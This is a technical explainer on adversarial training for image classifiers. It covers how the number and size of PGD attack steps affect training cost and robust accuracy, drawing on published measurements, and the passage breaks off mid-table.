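# The number of attack steps in adversarial training and what they cost

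## How adversarial training works and why each attack step costs a full pass

Adversarial training is a method for making neural networks resistant to small, deliberately chosen changes in their inputs. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which take the pixel values of a picture and return a label such as "ship" or "frog". An ordinary classifier that labels a picture correctly will often mislabel it after someone shifts the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. Before each update of the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), adversarial training searches for a harmful change to every picture in the current batch. The network then trains on the changed pictures under their correct labels.

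The search usually takes several steps, and each step requires about as much computation as an ordinary training update. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) estimates that adversarial training takes 3 to 30 times as much computation as ordinary training, depending on the number of steps.

### The objective

An attacker who could change a picture without limit could replace the frog with a ship, so the change has to be bounded. This bound is called the perturbation budget, written ε. In its most common version, ε limits each colour value of each pixel separately. These values run from 0 to 255, and a budget of 8/255 lets each one move up or down by at most 8 levels. Pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection of small photographs in ten classes, have 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, so an attacker can change 3,072 values. The allowed pictures fill a box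 around the original, known as an ℓ∞ ball.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the standard formulation. Training should find the weights θ that solve

```
min over θ  of  E(x,y) [  max over δ with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε  of  L(θ, x + δ, y)  ]
```

where x is a picture, y its correct label and δ the perturbation added to the pixels. L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse, and E stands for the average over the data. The formula reads from the inside out. The inner maximization looks for the allowed perturbation that hurts most, with the weights held still. The outer minimization then adjusts the weights to bring that worst-case loss down.

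If the inner maximum is low enough for a given picture, no change within the budget can fool the network on it. This holds only for the true maximum, and a real search may return a perturbation within the budget whose loss is well below it. The number of attack steps matters because it helps determine the size of that gap.

### One-step and multi-step attacks

No formula gives the inner maximum for a deep network, but the gradient can be computed. Training already uses backpropagation, which works backwards from the loss to find how it would change with each weight. Carrying the same calculation one layer further, to the input, shows how the loss would change with each pixel.

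Close to the original picture the loss is roughly linear in the pixels, so that L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …, where gᵢ is the gradient for pixel value i. Each term in that sum is largest when δᵢ goes all the way to the edge of its range in the direction of gᵢ's sign. The size of gᵢ drops out. The result is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014:

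```
x_adv = x + ε · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, x, y) )
```

FGSM would solve the inner problem exactly if the loss were linear across the whole box. The loss is often close to linear when ε is small. With a larger ε, the loss surface curves, and the best direction at the centre may not be the best one near the edge.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, deals with the curvature by taking shorter steps and computing a new gradient after each:

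```
δ₀    =  a random point in the box (or zero)
δₜ₊₁  =  clip( δₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, x + δₜ, y) ),  −ε,  +ε )
```

Each step moves every pixel value by the step size α. Clipping, the "projection" in PGD's name, then moves any value outside the box back to the nearest edge. The attack increases the loss, but it is called "descent" because it is gradient descent on the negative of the loss. If PGD starts from zero perturbation and takes one step with α = ε, it is the same as FGSM.

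### The training loop

PGD-K training places K of these steps before every weight update:

```
for each minibatch (x, y):
    δ ← random point with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε
    repeat K times:
        g ← gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to x        [one full pass]
        δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(g), −ε, +ε)
    update θ using the gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y)
        with respect to θ                                       [one full pass]
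```

The update in the last line treats δ as a constant, even though the attack used the weights to find it. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions by showing that the gradient at the inner maximizer gives a descent direction for the min-max problem. Real networks don't meet two of the theorem's conditions, because common network components put kinks in the loss and PGD finds only an approximate maximizer. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged both gaps and relied instead on experiments, in which the loss on attacked pictures fell steadily during training. They also saw no benefit in restarting the attack several times per batch, because each picture gets a new random start each time it is used in training.

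Their 2017 settings became common. On CIFAR-10 they used ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale and 7 steps of size 2. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they used ε = 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 and 40 steps of size 0.01. Later work on CIFAR-10 often uses 10 steps with the same ε, as the baselines in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) do.

### Counting the passes

A full pass consists of a forward computation, which runs the images through every layer to compute the loss, and a backward computation, which carries gradients from the loss back through every layer. Each attack step needs both because it uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input pixels, which can only be computed by going back through all the layers.

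Each training update with a K-step attack takes K full passes for the attack and one more for the weight update, while ordinary training takes only the one for the weight update. PGD-K training therefore takes about K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. That is about 8 times as much for the 7-step CIFAR-10 setting and 41 times for the 40-step MNIST setting. Shafahi and colleagues give the same K + 1 factor, and *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) likewise gives two, three and four times the backward passes of ordinary training for attacks of one, two and three steps. Some papers round the factor to K. Several later methods need less computation because they share passes between the attack and the weight update, or cut passes short.

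The ratio K + 1 slightly overstates how much computation PGD-K takes relative to ordinary training. During a backward computation, each layer passes the gradient to the layer before it and computes the gradient for its own weights. These two jobs take similar amounts of computation, and an attack step needs only the first. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counts the operations for language models, which process text in units called tokens. For a model with N parameters and D tokens, it counts 2ND operations for the forward computation and 2ND for each of the two backward jobs. A training pass then takes 6ND operations and an attack step 4ND, so PGD-K takes (4K + 6)/6, or 1 + 2K/3, times as many operations as ordinary training. For seven steps, that is 5.7 times instead of 8. The saving appears only if the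 code skips the weight gradients during the attack.

### Measured times

Shafahi and colleagues report that ordinary training on CIFAR-10 took 780 minutes and 7-step adversarial training took 5,418, or 6.9 times as long. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, training took 811 minutes with no attack, 2,053 with two steps and 5,157 with seven. These three times lie on a straight line, with each step adding about 621 minutes, or 77% of an ordinary training run.

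Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better Than Free*, timed single epochs (an epoch is one sweep through the training pictures). An epoch took 13.08 seconds with one full pass per minibatch, 25.36 seconds with one-step training and 104.94 seconds with 7-step training. One-step training therefore took 1.9 times as long as a single pass and 7-step training 8.0 times as long, almost exactly matching the K + 1 rule. We would expect a ratio this close to 8 if the code computes the weight gradients at every attack step and discards them.

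The longest series comes from Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, who trained a small network on MNIST with up to 40 steps and fitted a line to the seconds per epoch:

```
T(K) ≈ 5.4 + 2.65 K
```

They read the fixed term as the time for an ordinary training epoch and the second term as the time for one input-gradient computation over the training set. The fit is good throughout. It predicts 8.1 seconds at K = 1 (7.8 measured), 31.9 at K = 10 (32.3 measured) and 111.4 at K = 40 (110.5 measured).

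| Measurement | K | Time relative to one-pass training | K + 1 | 1 + 2K/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 7 | 6.9 | 8 | 5.7 |
| Shafahi and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 2.3 |
| Shafahi and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 7 | 6.4 | 8 | 5.7 |
| Wong and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 1.9 | 2 | 1.7 |
| Wong and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 7 | 8.0 | 8 | 5.7 |
| Johnson and Rim, MNIST | 10 | 6.0 | 11 | 7.7 |
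| Johnson and Rim, MNIST | 40 | 20.5 | 41 | 27.7 |

On CIFAR, the measured ratios fall between the two counts or at the upper one. On MNIST they fall below both, because each attack step adds only about half the time of an ordinary epoch. This is probably because a small network on small batches spends much of its time on work that happens once per batch regardless of K, such as loading data and updating the weights. Training time grows linearly with K in every set-up, but the time each step adds ranges from about half an ordinary pass to a full one.

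### Why the steps cannot run side by side, and why memory stays flat

A graphics processor attacks all the pictures in a minibatch at once, and several processors can divide a large batch between them. But the K steps of one attack must run in order, because each step needs the gradient at the point where the previous step ended. Johnson and Rim give this as the reason why the steps cannot be reorganized like the independent terms in their own method. Extra hardware can shorten each pass, but every weight update still requires K + 1 passes in sequence.

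Unlike computation, peak memory need not grow with the number of attack steps. The largest temporary item in training is usually the set of intermediate results that the forward pass stores for the backward pass. Once an attack step has its gradient, the program can discard those results and keep only the perturbation, which is no bigger than the images. The next step reuses the same space. The weight update treats δ as a constant, so no intermediate results from earlier steps have to stay in memory for the final backward pass.

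Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, measured training time and peak memory under uniform conditions. On CIFAR-10, one-step FGSM training took 1,996 seconds and used 1.39 gigabytes, while multi-step PGD training took 6,954 seconds and used 1.30 gigabytes. A PGD variant that also keeps a running average of the weights, and so stores a second copy of them, took 7,027 seconds and used 1.39 gigabytes. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with larger images, FGSM and the averaging variant both peaked at 4.56 gigabytes, but FGSM took 8,109 seconds and the variant took 28,573. These results suggest that a network that can be trained with FGSM can also be trained with PGD on the same memory, but that training takes three to four times as long.

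### What else goes into the total

The number of steps multiplies a base cost that other choices set:

```
total cost ≈ epochs × pictures per epoch × (K + 1) × cost of one full pass per picture
```

The last factor grows with the size of the network and the pictures. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) estimates training compute this way, multiplying the number of operations needed to classify one picture by 27 for an adversarial training step, then by the number of training pictures.

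These other factors can easily outweigh the number of attack steps. Wong and colleagues ran the public training code of Mądry and colleagues on their own hardware, where 205 epochs of 7-step training took 1,456 seconds each, or about 83 hours in total. They then reached 45% robust accuracy, close to the original result, in 17.5 minutes, still with a 7-step attack. A learning-rate schedule that rises and then falls cut the number of epochs from 205 to 10, a factor of about 20. A smaller network, lower-precision arithmetic and presumably some differences in code cut the time per epoch by a further factor of 14.

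Lowering numerical precision alone gives a smaller speedup. Mixed-precision training is faster on recent graphics processors because it does much of its arithmetic with 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, it cut one of Wong and colleagues' runs from 52.20 to 38.76 hours with the same number of epochs. Readers therefore can't infer much about how long the attack steps take from a training time reported without the number of epochs, the network and the precision.

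### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that a network labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after an attack has tried to change its answer within the budget. The measured figure depends on the attack used. A successful attack proves that a picture is vulnerable, but a better attack might succeed where that one failed, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value.

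Measured accuracy falls as the attack gets stronger. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues correctly labels 87.3% of clean pictures, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. Their MNIST network correctly labels 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under 40-step PGD and 89.3% under 100-step PGD with 20 random starts.

A weak test is most misleading when it resembles the training attack. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) trained the same type of network on CIFAR-10 by several methods. When tested with FGSM, the network trained with plain FGSM scored 78.82% and the one trained with 10-step PGD scored 57.04%. By that test alone, FGSM training, which takes less computation, looks better by more than 20 points. Under 10-step PGD the order reverses, with the FGSM-trained network scoring 0.09% and the PGD-trained network 51.89%. The FGSM-trained network had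 become robust at the single point per picture that FGSM reaches but remained vulnerable almost everywhere else in the box, a failure that researchers call catastrophic overfitting. A comparison between different values of K is useful only if every network is tested with the same attack, one much stronger than any used in training.

Plain PGD with many steps does not always meet that standard. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced its failures to the fixed step size and to the usual choice of loss. Their remedy, AutoAttack, has become a standard measure. It runs four attacks and counts a picture as robust only if all four fail:

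- two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, with different loss functions;
- an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the network's output scores and no gradients at all.

Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 published networks without random components. They measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one network, and the drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them. The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was 44.04%, only slightly lower (by less than two points) than under 20-step PGD.

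### Gradient masking

Many of the large drops had a common cause, gradient masking. FGSM and PGD both follow the gradient, so they fail against a network whose gradients don't point towards harmful perturbations, even though these exist all around. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) explains that defences that depend on gradient masking exploit a weakness of certain attacks and leave the adversarial examples in place. Such defences were once very common. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients.

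Masking can arise by accident. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, depends on the probability the network assigns to the correct label, and its gradient shrinks towards zero as that probability approaches 1. Multiplying all the output scores by a large constant doesn't change the network's decisions, but it pushes the probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to exactly zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, so it stays in the same place however many steps it takes. Croce and Hein found a published network with almost this property, and dividing its scores by a constant was enough to make PGD work again.

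One practical test compares attacks with and without gradients. An attack with access to the gradient has strictly more information, so it should do better, and *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists this among the signs of healthy gradients. One of the CIFAR-10 defences in Croce and Hein's survey fails this test. The network kept 89.48% accuracy against their improved PGD with the cross-entropy loss, but only 35.82% against Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. When they switched PGD to their alternative loss, accuracy fell to 0.00%.

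## Choosing the step size for a given number of steps

The strength of a PGD attack depends on the step size α as well as the number of steps K. Each step moves every pixel value by α, so after K steps a pixel value lies at most K × α from its starting point. If this distance, called the reach of the attack, is too small, part of the perturbation budget goes unused, but steps that are too large overshoot the most harmful perturbations.

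### How far K steps can go

With the common CIFAR-10 budget of ε = 8/255 and a step size of α = 2/255, a pixel that starts at its clean value is 8 levels from either edge of its allowed range, so it can reach either edge in four steps. A random start can put the pixel anywhere in that range, so it may have to cross all 16 levels from one edge to the other, which takes eight steps.

Now cut K to 3 and keep α the same, which gives a reach of 6 levels. From the clean picture, no pixel value can get to the edge. From a random start, a pixel value gets there only if it begins within 6 levels of the edge that raises the loss. Even if the gradient never changes sign, that is true of only 6/16 of them, or 37.5%. The general formula is

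```
share of pixel values that can get to the better edge = min(1, Kα / 2ε)
```

With the seven steps that Mądry and colleagues used, the share is 87.5%. Training with three steps of 2/255 is therefore weaker than training with seven because the attack both computes fewer gradients and covers less of the box. Comparing the two runs doesn't show how much of the lost robustness comes from each.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, found step-size effects in training that fit this geometry. When their 2-step attack started from the clean picture, α = ε/2 worked best; two steps of that size take a pixel value exactly to the edge. With a random start, α = ε gave better robustness than α = ε/2; two steps of size ε span the whole range. Their 2-step baseline reached 48.43% robust accuracy, while a 3-step baseline from another paper had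 reached only 32.51% on an easier test. They name step size as a possible explanation, though the two baselines also differed in other ways.

If K steps of size α add up to exactly ε, a pixel value that starts from the clean picture can change by the full ε only if its gradient keeps the same sign at every step. A single reversal leaves it 2α short. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) tested five step sizes on cybersecurity classifiers, which take tables of numbers instead of pictures. With ten steps and α at a tenth of the largest budget, PGD was weaker than one-step FGSM. PGD grew stronger with every increase in α but overtook FGSM only at about five times that step size.

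### Overshoot and cycling

Larger steps help the attack reach the edge of the allowed range, but they can overshoot a maximum inside it. The sign function discards the size of the gradient, so the steps do not shrink as the attack nears the maximum. Suppose the loss is highest when a certain pixel value is 3 levels above its original. With α = 8/255, the attack moves the pixel back and forth between 0 and 8 levels above the original, never closer than 3 levels to the best value. With α = 2/255, it ends up alternating between 2 and 4 levels, always within 1 level of the best value. Overshooting does no harm when the best value is at the edge of the range, because clipping returns the pixel to the edge.

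In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) ran PGD with α = ε/4 for up to 1,000 steps against 12 networks with published defences. When the attack failed on an image, the perturbation often ended up alternating between two points on the surface of the box or repeating a longer loop. Plain PGD can't leave such a loop, because the same point always gives the same gradient and therefore the same next step. Doldo and colleagues stored a short fingerprint of each perturbation and stopped the attack as soon as one recurred. This cut the total number of steps by up to 96% without changing the measured robust accuracy, although the reduction was less than 2% for two of the networks.

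They suggest that stopping early could also speed up adversarial training, but they ran no training experiment. The saving would probably be small, because training attacks usually stop at around ten steps, while the median attack on pictures that resisted ran for between 33 and 1,000, depending on the network. The main concern in a short attack is overshooting, which can affect individual pixel values from the second step onwards.

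An attack with fewer steps therefore needs a larger α to reach as far, which makes it less precise. Two steps of 4/255 from the clean picture can reach the edge, but each pixel value can only end up changed by −8, 0 or +8 levels. Eight steps of 1/255 can reach just as far, and each pixel value can end up at any of nine levels.

### Constant step sizes

The rules in use differ in how α depends on K, on the step number t (counted from 0) and on the gradient:

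```
fixed          α = the same value for every K
proportional   α = r · ε / K               (r is the reach in units of ε)
decaying       αₜ = ½ ε · 0.8ᵗ   or   αₜ = ε / (t + 5)
random         α drawn uniformly from 0 to 2a, for each pixel value and step
line search    αₜ = the first of α₀, α₀/2, α₀/4, … that raises the loss enough
```

With a fixed step size, the maximum distance an attack can move is proportional to the number of steps, K, so a step size that works well in a long test can be a poor choice for short training. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) compares six step sizes from ε down to ε/75 in 150-step tests. When the budget limited the change to each pixel, ε/10 was the best on average. Five training steps of that size would cover only half the distance from the clean image to the edge of the allowed region.

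The proportional rule keeps the reach constant. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) reports ImageNet training results for this rule, using a 152-layer network and ε = 16/255. Its attack pushes each image towards a randomly chosen wrong class, and is easier to resist than an attack that can aim for any error.

| Training steps K | α (levels) | Reach (levels) | Reach / ε | Accuracy, 10-step test | Accuracy, 2,000-step test |
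|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 1.25 | 54.0% | 35.9% |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 1.25 | 53.6% | 36.8% |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 1.25 | 54.1% | 38.2% |
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 1.88 | 52.5% | 39.2% |

Between 5 and 20 steps, only the number and size of the steps changed, and accuracy in the long test rose by 2.3 points. The last row combines ten more steps with a longer total reach, so it doesn't separate their effects. No run cut K to 5 while leaving α at 1, so the results don't measure how much rescaling α helped.

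### Decaying and random step sizes

A decaying α can avoid the trade-off between reach and precision by starting with long steps and ending with short ones. Over ten steps, the rule ½ε · 0.8ᵗ gives a total reach of about 2.2ε, more than half of it in the first three steps.

*Playing it Safe* (2019) describes using both decaying formulas to train classifiers that may decline to answer. In the experiments with ε = 0.3, the attack used ε/(t + 5) and ran until it converged. This combination proved necessary to keep the network from masking its gradients. The result supports using decay in training, but it is qualitative and doesn't separate the effect of shrinking the steps from the effect of taking more of them.

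The best-known rule for decaying the step size comes from Auto-PGD, the PGD variant in the AutoAttack test. Auto-PGD starts with α = 2ε. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes how it halves the step size at certain checkpoints if either of two conditions holds, then restarts from the best point found so far. Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step soon stopped improving, while Auto-PGD kept raising the loss. Doldo and colleagues, however, found that their fixed-step attack with α = ε/4 was stronger than Auto-PGD on five of seven CIFAR networks. Neither comparison involved training with the adaptive rule.

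Random step sizes can also break up cycles. In *WITCHcraft*, Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019) drew a new α for every pixel value at every step, uniformly between 0 and 2a, so that the average step was a. They attacked the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had released. Its accuracy was 47.04% after 20 ordinary steps, 45.92% after 20 random steps and 45.29% after 100 ordinary steps. Random steps therefore achieved nearly two thirds of the effect of 80 additional steps without requiring any more passes. Some of that gain may reflect a poor choice of the fixed α, since Chiang and colleagues also found that tuning it made ordinary PGD stronger. They hoped the method would reduce the computation needed for adversarial training but did not train a network with it.

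### Line search

A line search tries a large step first and halves it until the loss rises enough. Xiong and Hsieh (2020), in *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer*, put one inside adversarial training and compared it directly with a constant α. Their attack accepts a step once

```
L(x′ + αp)  ≥  L(x′) + 0.0001 · α · ‖p‖²
```

where x′ is the current perturbed picture and p the gradient of the loss there. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST with ten attack steps per update:

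| Training attack | Accuracy under 10-step PGD | Accuracy under PGD with line search |
|---|---|---|
| 10-step PGD, constant α | 87.33% | 86.09% |
| 10-step PGD, line search | 88.71% | 88.00% |

The line search added 1.4 points in the ordinary test and 1.9 in the stronger one. This is direct evidence that α affects the trained network's robustness even when K stays the same. But the result covers one small network on an easy dataset, and Xiong and Hsieh did not check whether a better constant α would have closed the gap.

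The two runs also differ in computation, because every trial step needs another forward computation to find the new loss, which is roughly half the work of an attack step. Xiong and Hsieh judged the method impractical for this reason. They then trained a recurrent network with only 120 parameters that turns each pixel's gradient into an update. In *LAS-AT* (2022), a second network chooses α for each picture, but it also chooses K and ε, so the method doesn't isolate the effect of step size.

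Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026) still use line search in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, starting it from an estimate of how sharply the loss curves, which they get by comparing the last two gradients. They argue that a small fixed step wastes computation, while a large one can make the attack diverge. Unlike standard PGD, their attack penalizes large perturbations instead of strictly limiting their size. They tried constant and adaptive steps for each training method and reported whichever did best, so they give no separate results for the line search.

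### Steps without the sign function

All the arithmetic of reach depends on the sign function. Without it, each pixel value moves in proportion to its own gradient, and K × α no longer limits the distance. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking PGD Attack*, explain why simply deleting the sign function works badly. Many pixel values have small gradients and hardly move, while others hit the edge, where clipping erases the information about how strongly the gradient was pushing them. Their alternative keeps an unclipped running total h and clips only the copy that goes into the network:

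```
hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + α · ∇L(x + clip(hₜ, −ε, +ε))
```

In 7-step tests on a robust CIFAR-10 network, this attack reduced accuracy to 42.88% and sign-based PGD reduced it to 43.19%, even though PGD pushed more pixel values to the edge of the perturbation budget (86.9% against 70.6%). Using more of the budget therefore doesn't guarantee a stronger attack.

The differences in training were far larger:

| Network, CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | K | Trained with sign-based PGD | Trained without the sign function |
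|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 5 | 29.32% | 44.67% |
| ResNet | 10 | 38.15% | 47.16% |
| WideResNet | 5 | 37.86% | 52.15% |
| WideResNet | 10 | 48.33% | 52.19% |
| Plain convolutional network | 5 | 26.00% | 42.76% |
| Plain convolutional network | 10 | 41.35% | 43.03% |

These gains of up to 17 points are questionable because the PGD baselines are unusually low. Teymourian and colleagues measured 51.89% for 10-step PGD training on CIFAR-10, also under a 10-step attack, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion's 2-step baseline reached 48.43% under a much stronger attack. The architectures differ, but a 5-step baseline of 29% suggests a problem with its training. An attack that beats PGD by a fraction of a point in testing also seems unlikely to add 15 points when used for training. Yang and colleagues say they tuned the step sizes of both methods, so a poorly chosen α is not an obvious explanation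 for the low baselines.

The only test was a 10-step PGD attack, which can't rule out that some of the gain comes from gradient masking. An AutoAttack evaluation against a well-tuned PGD baseline would help show whether it does.

### Comparing step counts fairly

To measure the benefit of additional steps, researchers should change α along with K. For example, comparing three steps with the seven used by Mądry and colleagues requires raising α from 2/255 to about 4.7/255 to keep the reach, Kα, at 14/255. Researchers should also report Kα/ε and whether the attack starts from the clean image or a random point, since a random start can double the distance to the edge. If computing time allows, trying several values of α for each K is better still, because the best reach may differ between values of K.

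The ImageNet results depend heavily on the test used. The network trained with 5 steps scored 1.5 points higher than the one trained with 30 in the 10-step test, but 3.3 points lower in the 2,000-step test. The gap between tests was more extreme for another network in the same paper, which was trained on a mixture of clean pictures and pictures attacked with 5 steps. Its accuracy was 41.5% in the 10-step test and 0.0% in the 2,000-step test.

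In tests, as in training, an attack can move a pixel no farther than the number of steps times the step size. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* uses a default step size of 1 level in its tests, so ten steps cover only 10 of the 16 levels between the clean picture and the edge of the box. A short test with small steps can therefore miss much of the box, including regions that the training attack also never reached.

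## How much robustness each additional attack step adds

In standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, each attack step beyond the tenth adds about 0.1 percentage points of robust accuracy or less. Earlier steps usually add more, but estimates range from almost nothing to several points per step. The estimates differ partly because of step size, since researchers who vary the number of steps often also change how far the attack can move in total.

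### From 1 to 16 steps on CIFAR-10

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, trained a 28-layer network with 36 million weights at ε = 8/255, using 1 to 16 attack steps. They repeated the sweep with 500,000 additional photographs labelled by an ordinary classifier. For each setting they trained two networks, chose the one that did better against a 40-step attack on validation pictures, and measured its robust accuracy on the full test set. Their final test combined AutoAttack's two versions of PGD with a third attack. On a reference network it gave a robust accuracy of 53.38%, almost the same as the 53.42% from the full AutoAttack.

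| K | Passes per update (K + 1) | Reach (levels) | Robust accuracy | Points gained per extra pass | Robust accuracy, extra data | Points gained per extra pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 33.48% | – | 41.79% | – |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | 47.75% | 14.27 | 53.93% | 12.14 |
| 4 | 5 | 10 | 47.91% | 0.08 | 55.49% | 0.78 |
| 8 | 9 | 14 | 50.05% | 0.54 | 57.93% | 0.61 |
| 10 | 11 | 18 | 50.80% | 0.38 | 58.41% | 0.24 |
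| 16 | 17 | 29 | 51.31% | 0.09 | 58.87% | 0.08 |

Going from 10 to 16 steps takes 55% more computation and adds about half a point of robustness. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) counted the operations for code that skips the weight gradients during the attack. It found that 10-step training took 9 times as much computation as ordinary training, rather than 11, even though its loss function needed extra passes over the clean images. Skipping those gradients saves the same amount at every step, so it doesn't change the pattern in the table.

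The last gains, from 10 to 16 steps, are 0.51 and 0.46 points, about twice the variation between runs. Gowal and colleagues trained the 10-step network ten times and reported a spread of ±0.23 points, or ±0.25 with the extra data. The comparison also slightly favours 16 steps, because the 10-step figure is an average of ten runs and every other row shows the better of two. If the spread is a standard deviation, choosing the better of two runs would raise the result by up to 0.13 points on average. The gain is probably real, since it appears both with and without the extra data, but it is small, and Gowal and colleagues wrote in a footnote that more steps brought no significant improvement.

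The paper's text and table also differ on the gain from 4 to 8 steps, which is 2.59 points in the text but 2.14 points when calculated from the accuracies in the table. The other two gains quoted in the text match the table.

A more serious problem is that the reach of the attack grows along with the number of steps. They set the step size by the rule

```
α = max( 1.25 ε / K,  0.007 )
```

For 1, 2 and 4 steps, the first term is larger, which keeps the reach at 10 levels. From 8 steps onwards, the minimum of 0.007, or about 1.8 levels, applies instead, and the reach grows to 14, 18 and 29 levels. With a random start, the share of pixel values that can reach the better edge of their range rises from 62.5% at 4 steps to 89% at 8 and 100% at 10. The gain from 4 to 8 steps therefore reflects both more gradients and a longer reach.

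Without the extra data, the gain per pass jumps from 0.08 to 0.54 points when the reach starts to grow, which suggests that reach accounts for some of the gain, but there is no such jump with the extra data. A run with four steps of about 3.6 levels each, which would reach as far as the eight steps did, could separate the effect of reach from that of the number of steps. Ten steps can already carry a pixel value across its whole range, so the half-point gain from 10 to 16 steps probably comes from a more thorough search.

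The one-step row is a poor guide to how much a second step helps, because that network did badly even without an attack. It labelled only 70.31% of clean pictures correctly, against 87.84% for the two-step network. Catastrophic overfitting would explain this. If robust accuracy collapsed early in training, selecting the network on validation pictures would have kept a half-trained one from before the collapse. A second step made only a marginal difference in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023), which used half the perturbation budget (ε = 4/255) and networks with strong prior training.

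### Three, five and ten steps

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *You Only Propagate Once*, proposed a cheaper training method and trained ordinary PGD networks for comparison. On CIFAR-10 they used two networks, both with ε = 8/255, and tested them with 20-step PGD:

| Network | K | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet-34 | 3 | 90.07% | 39.18% | 1,134 |
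| Wide ResNet-34 | 5 | 89.65% | 43.85% | 1,574 |
| Wide ResNet-34 | 10 | 87.30% | 47.04% | 2,713 |
| ResNet-18 | 3 | 88.19% | 32.51% | – |
| ResNet-18 | 5 | 86.63% | 37.78% | – |
| ResNet-18 | 10 | 84.82% | 41.61% | – |

Each attack step added about 225 minutes to the larger network's training, almost as long as a complete ordinary training run (233 minutes). Each additional step raised its robust accuracy by 2.3 points between 3 and 5 steps, and by 0.6 points between 5 and 10. The smaller network gained slightly more per step, 2.6 points and then 0.8.

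These networks lost far more robustness at low step counts than those of Gowal and colleagues. The larger network lost 7.9 points when K fell from 10 to 3, while Gowal and colleagues lost only 3.1 points when they went from 10 steps to 2. Step size may explain much of this gap, because Gowal and colleagues took longer steps when they took fewer of them. Zhang and colleagues do not state the step size of their PGD training, but if they used 2/255, as they did in their tests, three steps could move a pixel value by only 6 levels. The two groups also used different networks and tests, and Gowal and colleagues kept the best weights from each run, so the comparison can't settle how much of the gap comes from step size.

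Zhang and colleagues found a much steeper decline on MNIST, with the usual budget of ε = 0.3. The table below adds the reach that each attack would have had with the step size of 0.01 that Mądry and colleagues used:

| K | Robust accuracy, 40-step PGD | Reach if α = 0.01 | Reach as a share of ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.39% | 0.05 | 17% |
| 10 | 77.00% | 0.10 | 33% |
| 40 | 96.56% | 0.40 | 133% |

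If Zhang and colleagues did use that step size, the 5-step attack could move each pixel value by only a sixth of the budget. With a random start, the network would have trained mostly on random noise, pushed slightly in a direction that increases the loss. That would be enough to explain most of the fall, and five steps of 0.08 each might have done much better. If they instead lengthened the steps as they reduced K, the fall would show that training on MNIST requires many gradient computations. Without the step size, these figures are weak evidence that 40 steps are necessary.

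### When fewer steps remove nearly all robustness

The value of additional steps also depends on which pictures the network trains on. Standard adversarial training uses only attacked pictures. In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille repeated their 5-, 10-, 20- and 30-step ImageNet runs under four other strategies. An older strategy puts clean and attacked pictures in the same batch. A variant called adversarial logit pairing also trains the network to give similar output scores to the clean and attacked versions of a picture.

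The other two strategies repeat these mixed ones with a change to batch normalization, a common component that rescales the values inside a network using their mean and variance across the batch. Xie and Yuille gave the network one set of normalization layers for clean pictures and another for attacked ones. The table shows accuracy under a 2,000-step attack with ε = 16/255:

| Training strategy | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 30 steps |
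|---|---|---|---|---|
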